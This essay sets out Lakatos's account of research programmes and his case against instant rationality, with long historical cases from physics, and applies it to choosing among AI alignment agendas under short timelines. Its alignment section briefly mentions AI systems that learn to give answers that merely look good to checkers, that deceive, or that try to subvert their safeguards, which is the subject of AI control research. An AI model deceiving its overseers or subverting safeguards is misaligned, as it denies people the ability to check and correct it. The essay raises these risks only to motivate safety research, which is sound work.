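# Lakatos on instant rationality, and judging research programmes under short AI timelines

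## Research programmes, and what AI timelines mean

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a philosopher of mathematics and science who fled Hungary in 1956 and made his career in Britain, mostly at the London School of Economics. Philosophers know him best for his "methodology of scientific research programmes", a theory of how to judge a line of research by its record over time. Lakatos thought a line of research could do badly for years and then recover, so he rejected what he called instant rationality, the idea that evidence can settle at once whether to keep or drop a theory. His theory is now of practical interest to AI safety researchers, who have several lines of research to choose among. Some of them expect very capable AI systems soon, perhaps sooner than a struggling line of research could recover.

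### Refuted theories that scientists keep

Karl Popper, whose department Lakatos joined in 1960, held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. In the simplest version of this view, an honest scientist states in advance which experimental result would make her give up a theory, and gives it up if that result occurs. Thomas Kuhn, an American historian of science, objected in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists do not behave like this. Every theory fails to fit some observation, so rejecting every theory that fails to fit would leave none. According to Kuhn, scientists mostly work within a shared framework, and when a result does not fit, they blame the researcher before the framework.

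The history of astronomy gives Kuhn some support. Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth orbits the Sun. If he was right, the nearest stars should shift slightly against the more distant ones over a year. Nobody detected this shift until 1838, long after astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves.

Lakatos agreed that scientists keep refuted theories, and thought them often right to do so. What he disliked was Kuhn's account of how they ever change their minds. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, complained that Kuhn had made the switch from one framework to another "a mystical conversion", something for social psychologists to study and beyond the reach of rules of reason. He wanted a theory on which it can be reasonable to keep a refuted theory and which still separates reasonable persistence from mere stubbornness. (He also thought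 that Kuhn had attacked a simplified Popper. Lakatos split Popper into three, numbered from zero to two, and built on the last. Popper, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), protested: "I am not a Trinity".)

### A planet off its course

Lakatos's favourite illustration is an invented case from his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). A physicist working before Einstein uses Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, along with the accepted facts about the bodies involved, to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from that path.

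The physicist keeps Newton's theory and proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling on the first. He works out its mass and orbit and asks an astronomer to look for it. No existing telescope could show anything so small, so the astronomer spends three years getting a bigger one built. If the new telescope shows the planet, everybody hails it as a victory for Newton. If it shows nothing, the physicist proposes that a cloud of cosmic dust hides the planet, calculates where the cloud must be, and asks for a satellite. If the satellite finds no cloud, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. This goes on until somebody finds something or everyone forgets the matter.

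Newton's laws alone are not enough to predict where a planet will be tonight. An astronomer also needs the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies, some optics for the telescope, and the assumption that nothing else is interfering. If C is the laws, A is all the other assumptions and O is the observation they jointly predict, then the prediction has the form "if C and A, then O". When astronomers observe not-O, they can infer that C and A are not both true, but logic alone does not determine which one to change.

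Lakatos built his vocabulary on that freedom. A research programme is a series of theories, each a revision of the one before, that share a *hard core* (C in the example). The programme's members agree to keep the hard core when a test fails and to change the *protective belt*, the auxiliary assumptions in A. This division is a decision about method that the evidence doesn't force on them. Lakatos called the rule against giving up the hard core the programme's negative heuristic.

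The *positive heuristic* is the programme's plan for which problems to take up next and how. Lakatos's example was Newton's own work. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed Sun. His third law ruled that model out, since the planet must pull on the Sun as well, so he let both revolve round their common centre of gravity. He added more planets, at first ignoring the pull of one planet on another. He replaced the points with solid balls, then made the balls spin, then let the planets attract each other. He started to look hard at the data only at about this point, after theory had prompted the earlier changes. Lakatos argued that Newton must have known that his first models were false, and roughly what would replace them, so he learned little from an observation that contradicted one of them. A researcher with a good plan can list the anomalies (the results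 that do not fit) and leave most of them for later.

### Progress and degeneration

Nothing so far stops a physicist from inventing planets and dust clouds forever. Lakatos therefore asks what each revision adds. The unseen planet is more than an excuse because it comes with a mass and an orbit, so anyone who points a good enough telescope at the right place should see something that nobody had a reason to expect before. A physicist who said only that "something" had disturbed the first planet would also save Newton's laws, but would give astronomers nothing to look for.

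Lakatos called a series of theories *theoretically progressive* if each new theory predicts some novel fact that its predecessor did not, and *empirically progressive* if observation confirms some of these predictions. A programme is *progressive* if it is both, and *degenerating* if it is not. Every revision has to predict something new, but Lakatos asked for confirmation only "every now and then". He counted the story of the stray planet as a fine piece of science if the last search succeeds, despite the earlier failures, but those failures look the same if no search ever succeeds.

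A programme can degenerate because its novel predictions fail or because it stops making any. Lakatos's stock example, Marxism, did both. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. Lakatos complained that when neither happened, they made up all their explanations after the event. He was not a neutral judge, since he had been a Stalinist official in Hungary, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a criterion that would leave Soviet Marxism outside science. But he applied the same test to physics that he admired. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, published in 1913, had a decade of great success. Then its formula for the light that two-atom molecules emit turned out to be wrong, and Bohr's followers replaced one term, m², with m(m+1). The new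 formula fitted the measurements, but Lakatos called the change "sadly ad hoc", and more patches like it followed.

Lakatos also had a version of his test for programmes that do not aim to predict facts. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to build a logic that would measure how far evidence supports a scientific theory. By Lakatos's account, he ended up with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Carnap had solved many problems along the way, but more and more of them were problems that his own earlier solutions had created. Lakatos called this degeneration too. His verdict on Carnap is open to dispute, but the criterion is still useful for any field whose main products are methods, where it can be awkward to ask whether a programme predicted a new fact.

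### What counts as a novel prediction

This test depends on the meaning of "novel". Lakatos first meant an unexpected fact, one that was improbable or even impossible in the light of earlier knowledge. For example, Einstein's general theory of relativity implied that two stars would appear a different distance apart at night than in the daytime, when an eclipse makes them visible near the Sun, which nobody had thought to check.

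Mercury's orbit was a problem for this definition. Its perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun in a way that Newton's theory cannot account for unless some other large body is pulling on the planet. There seems to be no such body. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades before Einstein's theory explained it. Most physicists count this explanation as a great success for Einstein, but on Lakatos's first definition it does not count in his theory's favour, because the fact was already known.

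In 1973 Elie Zahar, later a co-author of Lakatos's, proposed an amendment under which a prediction is novel if no rival programme makes it and the programme was not built to fit it. An old fact can then count as novel, but not if the theory was fitted to it, because citing it as evidence would be using it twice. Zahar held that Einstein had designed his theory to solve other problems and that the result about Mercury was an unexpected bonus, so it was novel. Lakatos accepted the change.

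Alan Musgrave objected in 1974 that the amendment makes credit depend on biography. Two scientists could publish the same theory and deserve different amounts of credit because they had been working on different problems. Carrier's *On Novel Facts* (1988) adds that historians often cannot find out which problems a scientist had in mind. They have traced Lavoisier's oxygen theory to his interest in effervescence, in the states of matter and in the composition of acids, and on Zahar's definition the facts that support the theory depend on which account is right. The philosopher John Worrall tried to repair the definition by considering the programme's heuristic instead of the scientist's private motives. Carrier found that this gave clear answers only in a few kinds of case, such as when someone adjusts a number in a theory to match a measurement, and these are not very common in the history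 of science. In other cases, whether a theory was built to fit a fact is a matter of judgement, and people can disagree about it in good faith.

### Elimination by a better rival

Lakatos's rule in 1968 was "no elimination without the acceptance of a better theory", so scientists should not drop even a degenerating programme until they have accepted a better one. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, he added that the better rival must explain the old programme's successes and also predict new facts. By that standard Einstein's programme eliminated Newton's. It explained what Newton's had explained, dealt with some known anomalies, including Mercury's orbit, and predicted that light would bend near the Sun, which the eclipse observations bore out. Wave mechanics replaced Bohr's programme in the same way. The anomaly in Mercury's orbit became a "refutation" of Newton only in hindsight, once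 Einstein's programme had replaced his.

Lakatos's view of a degenerating programme with no better rival is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his remarks on Marxism suggest a person may abandon such a programme, even without another theory of where capitalism is heading. In a footnote, Lakatos defined "rejecting" a programme as deciding to stop working on it.

### AI alignment and its timelines

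AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. This is difficult because developers train modern systems on large amounts of data and reward them for good answers, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. A system may therefore learn something other than what its developers had in mind, such as how to produce answers that look good to the person checking them. A goal that works well in training can also lead to bad behaviour in situations that training did not cover. Both problems get worse as systems become more capable, because their work becomes harder to check.

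Researchers disagree on how to solve this and have split into many alignment agendas, lines of research that each rest on some idea of how the work will help. In 2025 the consultancy Arb Research published its third annual review of technical AI safety, which covers dozens of these agendas. In the largest, which the review calls iterative alignment, researchers adjust a model's outputs through further training. The review estimates that more than 500 people work on it. Other researchers try to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, read a model's written reasoning for signs of deception, or have AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. Those working on agent foundations study the mathematics of what an agent or a goal is. Several agendas have something close to a hard core. Iterative alignment makes most sense if alignment is easier than building dangerous capabilities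 and if a model cannot deceive its trainers well without practice. Researchers working on AI control start from the more pessimistic supposition that the systems are already trying to subvert their safeguards, and look for ways to get useful work out of them anyway. A company can use several of these approaches together, but even agendas that do not contradict each other compete for researchers, money and time.

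AI timelines are forecasts of when AI systems will reach a stated level of capability. A forecaster might give even odds that by a certain year AI systems will be able to do any job that a person can do at a computer. Such a forecast can act as a deadline for alignment research, because much of that research, even if correct, is useful only if it arrives before the system it is for. A method for keeping dangerous material out of training data has to exist before training starts, and a tool for catching a deceptive system has to exist before people rely on that system. The forecast works as a deadline only if the capability it describes is the one that makes the method necessary, and if developers go ahead without waiting for the method. Forecasters also disagree by years about the dates, so the deadline is uncertain.

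Newton's followers faced no such deadline. The drift in Mercury's orbit went unexplained for decades without harming anyone. Lakatos drew most of his cases from science of that kind. He said that people should shelter a young programme "for a while", and that a beaten one has lost if no comeback follows "sustained effort", but he did not say how many years either phrase covers. AI progress may impose a time limit. A researcher whose agenda has gone badly for a long time has to decide whether to continue, knowing that it could still recover, but perhaps too late to be useful.

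## Why Lakatos held that no verdict comes at once

Lakatos argued that evidence cannot settle, when it first comes in, whether to go on with a struggling line of research. He made the argument in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, the 1970 essay that also contains the stray planet example, under the heading "the end of instant rationality". Most of that part is history. He takes several experiments that physicists remember as decisive and tries to show that they became decisive only years later.

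### Three hopes for a quick answer

Lakatos was arguing against three groups of philosophers. Justificationists, as he called them, wanted scientists to prove a theory before publishing it. They assumed that some facts are beyond dispute and that a theory can follow from them. Probabilists such as Carnap gave up on proof and hoped to calculate how far the evidence supports a theory. Lakatos joked that they wanted a machine to "flash up instantly" the number. They assumed that the theory and the evidence alone determine this number, so it wouldn't change if somebody later thought of a better theory or a new way to read the old data. Naive falsificationists, who follow the simplest version of Popper's view, thought that experiments could at least refute a theory quickly. They allowed experts time to repeat an experiment and agree on its result. After that they had little patience with anyone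 who kept the theory, because they assumed that experts who agree on a result also know which theory it refutes.

Lakatos thought that the meaning of a result depends partly on what people do afterwards, whereas all three groups assumed that a result has its full meaning as soon as someone obtains it.

### What later work does to a result

His argument starts with novel predictions, which make a programme progressive. It can take a long time to see that a prediction is novel. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, found a formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen gives off, and in 1913 Bohr's model of the atom implied the same formula. Lakatos wrote about this case before Zahar proposed his amendment, and dealt with it differently. He distinguished Balmer's claim about lines in a spectrum from Bohr's claim about the differences in energy between an electron's orbits. At first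 Bohr's claim could be read as a restatement of Balmer's, but once his programme had succeeded elsewhere, physicists could treat the energy levels as a fact in their own right.

The kinetic theory of heat, which holds that heat is the motion of molecules, took longer to be vindicated. For decades it seemed to do worse than a theory of heat that left molecules out. Then in 1905 Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. The theory had looked like a speculative redescription of old facts about heat, but it turned out to be a discovery about atoms. Anyone who compared the two programmes in 1890 by counting their novel facts would have undercounted those of the kinetic theory.

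Lakatos then turned to crucial experiments, which decide between two rivals that predict different results. He accepted that these are common inside a single programme, where a new version of a theory contradicts the old one, explains more, and wins when the experiment comes out its way. He thought experiments between two programmes were different, because the losing side's supporters can still change their protective belt. They have made a comeback if they produce a new version that predicts more than the last one and some of the extra predictions come true. If they try for long enough and fail, they have lost, and people then look back on the original experiment as crucial.

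Whether an experiment was crucial therefore depends on whether anyone on the losing side later finds a good revision, and nobody can know that on the day of the experiment. Lakatos held that there is no predictable limit to people's ability to invent new theories, or to the success that even false theories may have. His example was the physicist Thomas Young, who claimed that his double-slit experiment of 1802 had decided between the wave theory of light and Newton's particle theory. Other physicists agreed only much later, after Augustin Fresnel had developed the wave theory further and the Newtonians could not keep up.

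### The ether wind and the glow of hot bodies

Lakatos's best-known case is the Michelson–Morley experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a medium, the ether, and some expected the moving Earth to meet an ether wind. Albert Michelson looked for this wind in 1881, found none, and concluded that Fresnel's theory of an ether at rest was wrong and that George Stokes was right to say that the Earth drags the nearby ether along. Hendrik Lorentz then showed that Fresnel's theory predicted only half the effect that Michelson had calculated. Michelson tried again with Edward Morley in 1887, and the wind again seemed to be missing. Lorentz replied that bodies may change their dimensions as they move through the ether, which would hide the wind, though he admitted that nobody could yet test this.

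In 1897 Michelson looked for an ether wind higher up, where he had expected Stokes's theory to allow one, and again found none. He decided that he had been wrong in 1887 about which theory his experiment refuted, and he gave up Stokes's theory for Fresnel's.

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, did without the ether, explained why Michelson had found no ether wind and predicted many things that nobody had thought of. Physicists came to call Michelson's experiment one of the great negative results in science only after that, and not right away. When Michelson won the Nobel Prize in 1907, it was for his precision instruments, and the presentation speeches did not mention the ether. In 1925 Dayton Miller told the American Physical Society that he had overwhelming evidence of an ether wind. The audience stuck with Einstein, and Lakatos thought they were right to, since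 a successful programme can continue despite one awkward result, and the ether programme offered nothing new besides Miller's.

Lakatos treated another case the same way. Around 1900 Otto Lummer and Ernst Pringsheim measured the radiation that hot bodies give off, and their results did not fit the existing formulas. Max Planck found one that did, and later said that the measurements had led to the quantum theory, in which energy comes in small lumps. Lakatos pointed out that some of Einstein's early quantum work implied one of the refuted formulas, so the measurements counted against that work as much as against the older physics. Supporters of the older physics also kept defending it. In 1913 one of them, Love, told a meeting of British scientists that many other formulas might fit the data as well as Planck's. Another, Callendar, published his own formula and called the idea of a quantum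 "unthinkable". According to Lakatos, the measurements became strong evidence against the older physics only after the quantum programme had correctly predicted new things and the older one had only been patched.

### Energy conservation and beta decay, 1914–1936

Lakatos discussed beta decay most fully because the verdict in that case reversed more than once. The dispute was over the conservation of energy, the law that energy is never created or destroyed.

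In beta decay a radioactive nucleus throws out an electron. The nucleus starts and ends in states of definite energy, so every electron from a given kind of nucleus should come out with the same energy. In 1914 James Chadwick found that the energies instead vary continuously over a range. Nobody thought this threatened the law of conservation of energy. In 1922 Lise Meitner in Berlin and Charles Ellis in Cambridge proposed rival explanations, both consistent with the law. Meitner thought some of the electrons came from the outer part of the atom, while Ellis thought they all came from the nucleus.

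Doubt about the law came from research on light. Einstein had proposed in 1905 that light comes in packets, or quanta, and in 1922 Arthur Compton found that X-rays scatter off electrons as if quanta were colliding with them. Bohr disliked light quanta, and in 1924 he, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater published a theory that avoided them. *From the Light Quantum to the Photon* (2026) calls it the most systematic attempt to keep light continuous. In the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory, energy and momentum are conserved only on average over many events, so any single event may break the law.

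Slater had arrived with a different idea, in which waves guide the quanta. *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*, a history of quantum theory in these years, describes how Bohr and Kramers removed the quanta and added the statistical law, which Bohr had been considering since about 1921. Slater later said he had agreed against his better judgement. To account for Compton's result, Bohr and his co-authors made the strange move of attaching imaginary oscillators to each electron and letting the electron recoil at one speed and its oscillators at another.

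Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger, in Berlin, devised a test of the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory. If an X-ray quantum hits an electron, the scattered quantum and the recoiling electron should set off at the same moment. On the theory, an electron should recoil only now and then, with no link to any particular piece of scattered radiation. As Bonolis (2011) describes in *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi*, they sent a narrow beam of X-rays through hydrogen past two counters, one for the recoiling electron and one for the scattered quantum. They recorded both counters on fast film and looked for cases where both responded within a thousandth of a second. They found so many that, if the theory were right, the odds of getting them by chance were 1 in 400,000. Compton and Alfred Simon reached the same conclusion with a cloud chamber, which makes the tracks of particles visible.

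Bonolis calls the Bothe–Geiger test a crucial experiment. Compton took a similar view in his report to the 1927 Solvay Conference, whose proceedings appear in *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*. He said that only the experiments on individual scattering events were "crucial tests" between the two theories. Lakatos disagreed, writing that physicists dropped the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory partly because the new quantum mechanics of Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger had appeared as a powerful rival.

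The dates do not favour Lakatos here. *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023), a history of Max Born's late Nobel Prize, has experimenters already burying the theory at the end of 1924, and adds that most physicists were delighted. Heisenberg's first paper on the new mechanics came out around September 1925. Someone defending Lakatos could say that the theory of light quanta was the rival, and that it was available all along. But in that case an experiment did decide between two rivals more or less at once. (The imaginary oscillators survived. Kramers used them in a formula for how atoms scatter light, and Heisenberg built on that formula. This was hardly a comeback for the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory, though, since *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota* shows that Kramers had the formula before the theory existed.)

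Bohr gave up the theory, but still suspected that energy conservation would fail inside the nucleus. The evidence from beta decay then got worse for conservation. In 1927 Ellis and William Wooster put radium E, a form of bismuth, inside a calorimeter thick enough to absorb its radiation, and measured the heat. As Brown explains in *The idea of the neutrino* (1978), if all the electrons started with the same energy and some lost part of it on the way out, the lost energy would still turn up as heat, and the heat per decay would match the electrons' maximum energy. Instead it matched the average. Meitner confirmed this with a better version of the experiment and found no gamma rays that could be carrying the rest away. IN2P3, the French institute for nuclear and particle physics, calls the 1927 experiment decisive in its history of the neutrino. The experiment established that the spread of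 energies was real, but not where the missing energy had gone.

In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed an answer, which he called "a desperate remedy", in a letter to a physics meeting in Tübingen. He suggested that a light particle with no electric charge leaves the nucleus along with each electron, and that the two share a fixed amount of energy. He called it a neutron, and Enrico Fermi renamed it the neutrino after Chadwick discovered the heavier particle now called the neutron. Pauli admitted that the idea looked unlikely, since people would probably have seen such particles long before. He had a second reason for proposing it, which Brown thinks most accounts neglect. Physicists believed that nuclei consisted of protons and electrons, which gave the wrong spin for nitrogen, and he hoped that the new particle would correct that as well.

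Pauli's particle, like the unseen planet, was something nobody had observed, proposed to save a law, and it too could be tested. If the electron shares a fixed amount of energy with another particle, it can never carry more than that amount, so the range of electron energies should have a sharp upper limit. Pauli thought that if energy balances only on average, the range should instead tail off without a definite end. In 1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott argued for a sharp limit, and in 1934 W. J. Henderson's measurements supported it. Lakatos counted this as a successful novel prediction.

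It did not change many minds at first. Lakatos reports that in these years most leading physicists thought conservation of energy breaks down in the nucleus. Meitner gave up on the law in 1933, because every way of saving it required a second process in the decay and nobody had found one. Lakatos agreed that the attempt to keep the law in the nucleus was degenerating at that point, so by his own test the programme that eventually won would have been judged badly in 1933.

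Fermi's theory of beta decay followed in 1933 and 1934. Pauli had at first imagined that the neutrino sat inside the nucleus, but in Fermi's theory the decay creates both the neutrino and the electron. The theory is still the basis of the modern one, but Lakatos notes that it predicted no new fact at first and clashed with the data on radium E, the substance that most experimenters were using. Radium E later turned out to be a very special case. According to Brown, a theory by Guido Beck and Kurt Sitte in which energy is not conserved received as much time as Fermi's at a London conference in the autumn of 1934.

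Early in 1936 the American physicist Robert Shankland reopened the question that Bothe and Geiger had seemed to close. Using gamma rays and newer counters, he looked for pairs of scattered quanta and recoiling electrons with five scattering materials, from air to paraffin. He found no more pairs than he would expect by chance. Paul Dirac welcomed the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory back and mocked the neutrino as something its supporters had invented to make the energy balance. Peierls (1936), in *Interpretation of Shankland's Experiment*, wrote that anyone who accepted the result had to conclude either that the energy left in some unknown form or that energy is not conserved.

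That October The Spectator (1936) reported that everyone interested in atomic physics had been talking about Shankland's result, which it called a crucial experiment. Three teams, one English, one Danish and one German, had repeated the work, and all three found against him. "We are back where we were", the magazine concluded. The Danish team worked at Bohr's institute, and Bohr now wrote that the reasons for doubting the law in beta decay were "largely removed". Lakatos thought Bohr was lucky. By the standards of the 1970 essay, Bohr had praised Fermi's programme too soon, because nobody could yet detect serious progress in it.

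Lovas (2013), in *The Experiment*, dates the confirmation of the neutrino to about 1956, some 26 years after Pauli's letter. Yet according to a popular article from 1959, physicists chose the neutrino after "only the briefest vacillation". Lakatos quoted this as an example of how people rewrite history to make the right answer look obvious.

Lakatos's account of the case is good, but it proves less than he wanted. The 1925 verdict that energy is conserved in each collision between X-rays and electrons has stood ever since, apart from the 1936 scare, which was over within a year. The opinion physicists reversed was that the law fails in the nucleus, and no experiment had shown that it does. They had inferred it from years of failing to find the missing energy, which is much weaker evidence than Bothe and Geiger's. Lakatos also went too far in withholding judgement. In a footnote he called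 it "very doubtful" whether the neutrino programme was progressing between 1936 and 1950, and said the verdict on the later years was still unclear. If his test could not clearly show the programme's success by 1970, it was too slow to be of much use to the people working on it.

### The limits Lakatos set

Lakatos expected readers to complain that with this much tolerance "anything goes", and he set several limits. He would protect a budding programme from a powerful rival only if it would count as progressive without that rival. A beaten programme can come back only by making additional predictions and getting some of them right. He called it unscientific for its defenders merely to explain away the experiment that beat them or to restate the winner's theory in their own terms. Casting doubt on the experiment does not help them either, once the winner has moved ahead. He also kept his rule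 that a better rival can eliminate a programme or, as he sometimes put it, shelve it.

Lakatos (1970), in *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, added a rule about record-keeping. An opponent who is far behind may still recover, so no lead is conclusive, but people must record the scores of the rival sides and display them in public at all times. (Kuhn and Feyerabend objected that scores without a time limit do not tell anybody what to do.)

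Lakatos also judged programmes by which one predicted a new fact first and which only explained it afterwards. The followers of Copernicus predicted that Venus would show phases like the Moon's. Supporters of Tycho Brahe, who thought that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, could explain the phases too, but only after somebody had seen them. Lakatos counted this in the Copernicans' favour. He added that one programme's successes make its rival's task harder, because each new fact is an anomaly for the rival until the rival can explain it. He gave little weight to a prediction that came from an arbitrary patch rather than from the programme's own plan.

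Keeping score still takes judgement. Lakatos compared the scorers to a jury, which follows general directions and uses common sense, and he wanted people to be able to appeal against its verdicts. An accurate score for energy conservation in the nucleus in 1933 would have been low. It would have listed several failed attempts to find the missing energy, a particle that nobody had detected, and a promising explanation of the nitrogen problem. It would not have ruled out the programme's later success.

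### How far the argument reaches

"No verdict comes at once" can mean that no early verdict is final, or that none is good enough to act on. Lakatos's cases support only the first claim. Courts allow appeals, yet people go to prison while their appeals are pending. The physicists who accepted the Bothe–Geiger result in 1925 could not be certain it would stand, but they used light quanta for the next eleven years and were right to do so. When Shankland contradicted the result, the sensible response was to repeat the experiment, and three teams did so within months.

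The 1 in 400,000 is the probability of getting that many coincidences by luck if the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory is true. It does not include the chance of a fault in the counters or a mistake in the reasoning, which are the more likely ways for such a strong result to be wrong. Compton and Simon's independent cloud chamber result lowered that risk too, since the same fault was unlikely to appear in two such different instruments. Physicists could judge all of this without waiting decades.

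Probabilists can answer Lakatos in a similar way. They can assign a theory a probability now and revise it when a new rival appears or an old fact turns out to mean something else. The harder problem is that nobody can say how much probability to leave for theories no one has thought of yet. In 1930, physicists choosing between a broken law and a faulty experiment had no reason to leave much for an invisible particle. An early probability is therefore only as good as the list of possibilities behind it, which is a reason to treat it as tentative but not to ignore it.

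Lakatos was also too dismissive of scientists who decide quickly. He held that if they accept an experiment at once as a refutation, with no better theory to hand, their acceptance is not rational and needs an explanation from outside the logic of science. The strongest case against him comes from beta decay itself. Physicists had assumed that the laws of nature treat left and right alike, so that the mirror image of any process is also possible. In the winter of 1956–57 Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues found that cobalt nuclei, lined up in a magnetic field, emit more electrons in one direction than in the opposite one, which such laws do not allow. Franklin (2005), in *The Violation of Parity Conservation*, calls the discovery that the symmetry fails "perhaps the clearest case of a crucial experiment in the history of physics".

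A follower of Lakatos could answer that physicists were only choosing between two versions of one programme, a choice Lakatos allowed an experiment to settle. That may be right, but it is too easy to say afterwards. If every quick decision turns out to have been a choice within a programme, then the claim that experiments never decide between programmes no longer predicts anything, and Lakatos would call it degenerating. The history does give him some support. Franklin also reports that experiments from around 1930 had, in retrospect, already demonstrated the same violation, yet nobody recognised the published evidence for more than twenty years.

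The biggest gap in the argument is that Lakatos chose his own examples. A few good cases are enough to show that early verdicts can be wrong, as he intended, but not how often they are. He also wrote that "examples abound", and mentioned eighteenth-century experiments that people had wrongly accepted as crucial evidence against Galileo and Newton. But in all these cases somebody overturned the verdict, or the final one was slow to arrive. He did not count the programmes that looked beaten and never recovered. Historians write less about those, so a reader of the famous cases is likely to overestimate how common comebacks are. All his detailed cases also come from physics, where a rival theory often predicts a definite number that can be measured, and the record may look different in fields without that advantage. To find out how often early verdicts fail, one would have to list the programmes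 that looked beaten at some date and follow all of them, including those now forgotten.

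## Telling a young programme from a failing one

Suppose three research programmes have each gone five years without a usable result. Researchers in the first are still working out what their idea implies. Those in the second know what theirs implies but need an instrument that nobody can build yet. Those in the third have run out of ideas and spend their time explaining away failures. A list of results would not distinguish these programmes, yet Lakatos would protect the young one and be much harder on the failing one. The public score he asked for therefore has to include more than results.

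### What to record

A score sheet should start with the problem the programme set out to solve. It should then list every prediction, including failed and untested ones, with the date it was made, the date of any test, and whether a rival predicted the same thing.

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos pointed out that we can usually check on paper whether a new version of a theory predicts more than the last one, but confirming the extra predictions may take indefinitely long. He thought a programme could take decades of theoretical work to reach its first novel facts, and called it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to hold an early version to a strict test. So a long list of untested predictions is a good sign in a young programme, but needs explaining in an old one.

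The most useful entries are probably the changes to the protective belt. For each one, the scorer should note what prompted it and what else it predicted. Lakatos distinguished three ways in which a change can be ad hoc, all of them bad:

- It predicts nothing new. Galileo held that things on Earth naturally move in circles, but this ruled out nothing that the theories he wanted to improve had not ruled out already.
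- It predicts something new, but none of it comes true. George FitzGerald suggested that bodies shrink as they move through the ether. Popper called this untestable, but Lakatos replied that experimenters had tested it and that it had failed.
- It makes new predictions, and some may come true, but it has nothing to do with the programme's plan. Planck's radiation formula of 1900 fitted the measurements and even corrected them. Planck still regarded it as a lucky guess and began looking for its physical meaning the same day.

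Lakatos called a science immature when its changes have no plan behind them. In a mature science, a programme's plan indicates in advance what sort of auxiliary theories it will need. An immature science is a patched-up series of trials and errors, some of which may succeed. Lakatos thought that much of social psychology was immature, and cited the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had noticed that better experiments make a theory's tests harder to pass in physics and easier to pass in psychology. A theory in physics often predicts a number, which is harder to match when measurements are more precise. A theory in psychology may predict only that two groups will differ. Most groups differ a little, so with enough data the prediction will succeed whether or not the theory is true. A scorer should give such predictions little credit.

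Drift is harder to spot from inside a programme. Lakatos's *Changes in the problem of inductive logic* (1978) describes researchers so busy with technical puzzles that they stop asking how much of the original problem they have solved. Even a successful programme always creates some of its own puzzles, and a programme may move to a better problem than the one it started with. The bad case is Carnap's, where the programme's own problems replace the original one. Lakatos recommended stopping occasionally to compare the current problems with the original one, which is a good reason to put the original problem at the top of the sheet.

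The sheet should also record whether a rival programme explains more. A smaller sign of failure, which Lakatos put in a footnote, is that the programme's own measurements begin to contradict each other. For example, Michelson, who never gave up the ether, found no ether wind in 1887 but found one in 1925.

### Bohr's atom, 1913–1925

Bohr's programme is a good test of this scheme because it did very well and then badly within twelve years. By 1913 physicists had good evidence both that an atom is a small nucleus with electrons circling it and for a theory of electromagnetism on which those electrons should radiate away their energy and fall in. Bohr set the contradiction aside and carried on. Heilbron, in *Bohr's first theories of the atom*, describes this as Bohr's usual method of finding where a theory fails and exploiting the failure.

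The hard core was that an electron can stay only in certain orbits and gives off light only when it jumps from one to another. For hydrogen, this gives the wavelength λ of every line in the spectrum:

1/λ = R(1/m² − 1/n²)

Here R is a constant, and m and n are whole numbers with n larger than m. Each value of m gives a series of lines. Spectroscopists already knew Balmer's series, for m = 2, and the series for m = 3. Theodore Lyman found the one for m = 1 in 1914, and others found those for m = 4 in 1922 and m = 5 in 1924.

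The British spectroscopist Alfred Fowler had a counterexample. In 1912 he had published a series of lines, first seen in the light of a star, that he had produced in a tube of hydrogen and helium. He took them for hydrogen lines, but Bohr's formula had no place for them. Bohr answered that they came from helium that had lost one of its two electrons. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of hydrogen's, which multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by four. With m = 4 it then becomes

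1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/(n/2)²)

which is Balmer's formula with half-numbers allowed. The new series therefore closes in on the same limit as Balmer's, which was one of Fowler's reasons for thinking it was hydrogen. Bohr predicted that the lines would also appear in a tube of helium and chlorine, with no hydrogen in it, and they did.

Fowler accepted this, but pointed out that the measured wavelengths differed slightly from the predicted ones. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, but the nucleus and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity. Allowing for that changes the factor of 4 to about 4.0016, and Fowler agreed that this resolved the discrepancy.

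In 1914, an observer could have credited Bohr's programme with two confirmed predictions, one of a new hydrogen series and one about helium, and with turning a counterexample into a success. The programme still clashed with electromagnetism, and it had not explained the spectrum of ordinary helium or why hydrogen's lines are double when seen closely. It had no serious rival, and the observer could fairly have called it progressive, with known problems.

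In 1915 Arnold Sommerfeld, in Munich, let the orbits be ellipses, as Bohr had planned, and found to his surprise that this added no new energies. He then took into account that an electron's mass changes with its speed, as Einstein's theory requires, and each energy split into several close together. This explained the double lines, once physicists had corrected the old measurements.

By 1920 an observer could have added that success, but might also have noticed a lull. Lakatos's account dates no newly confirmed prediction between 1917 and 1921. Europe had been at war for part of that time, and the programme's proponents had not yet begun to patch it, so the observer should probably have recorded it as "progressive but quiet".

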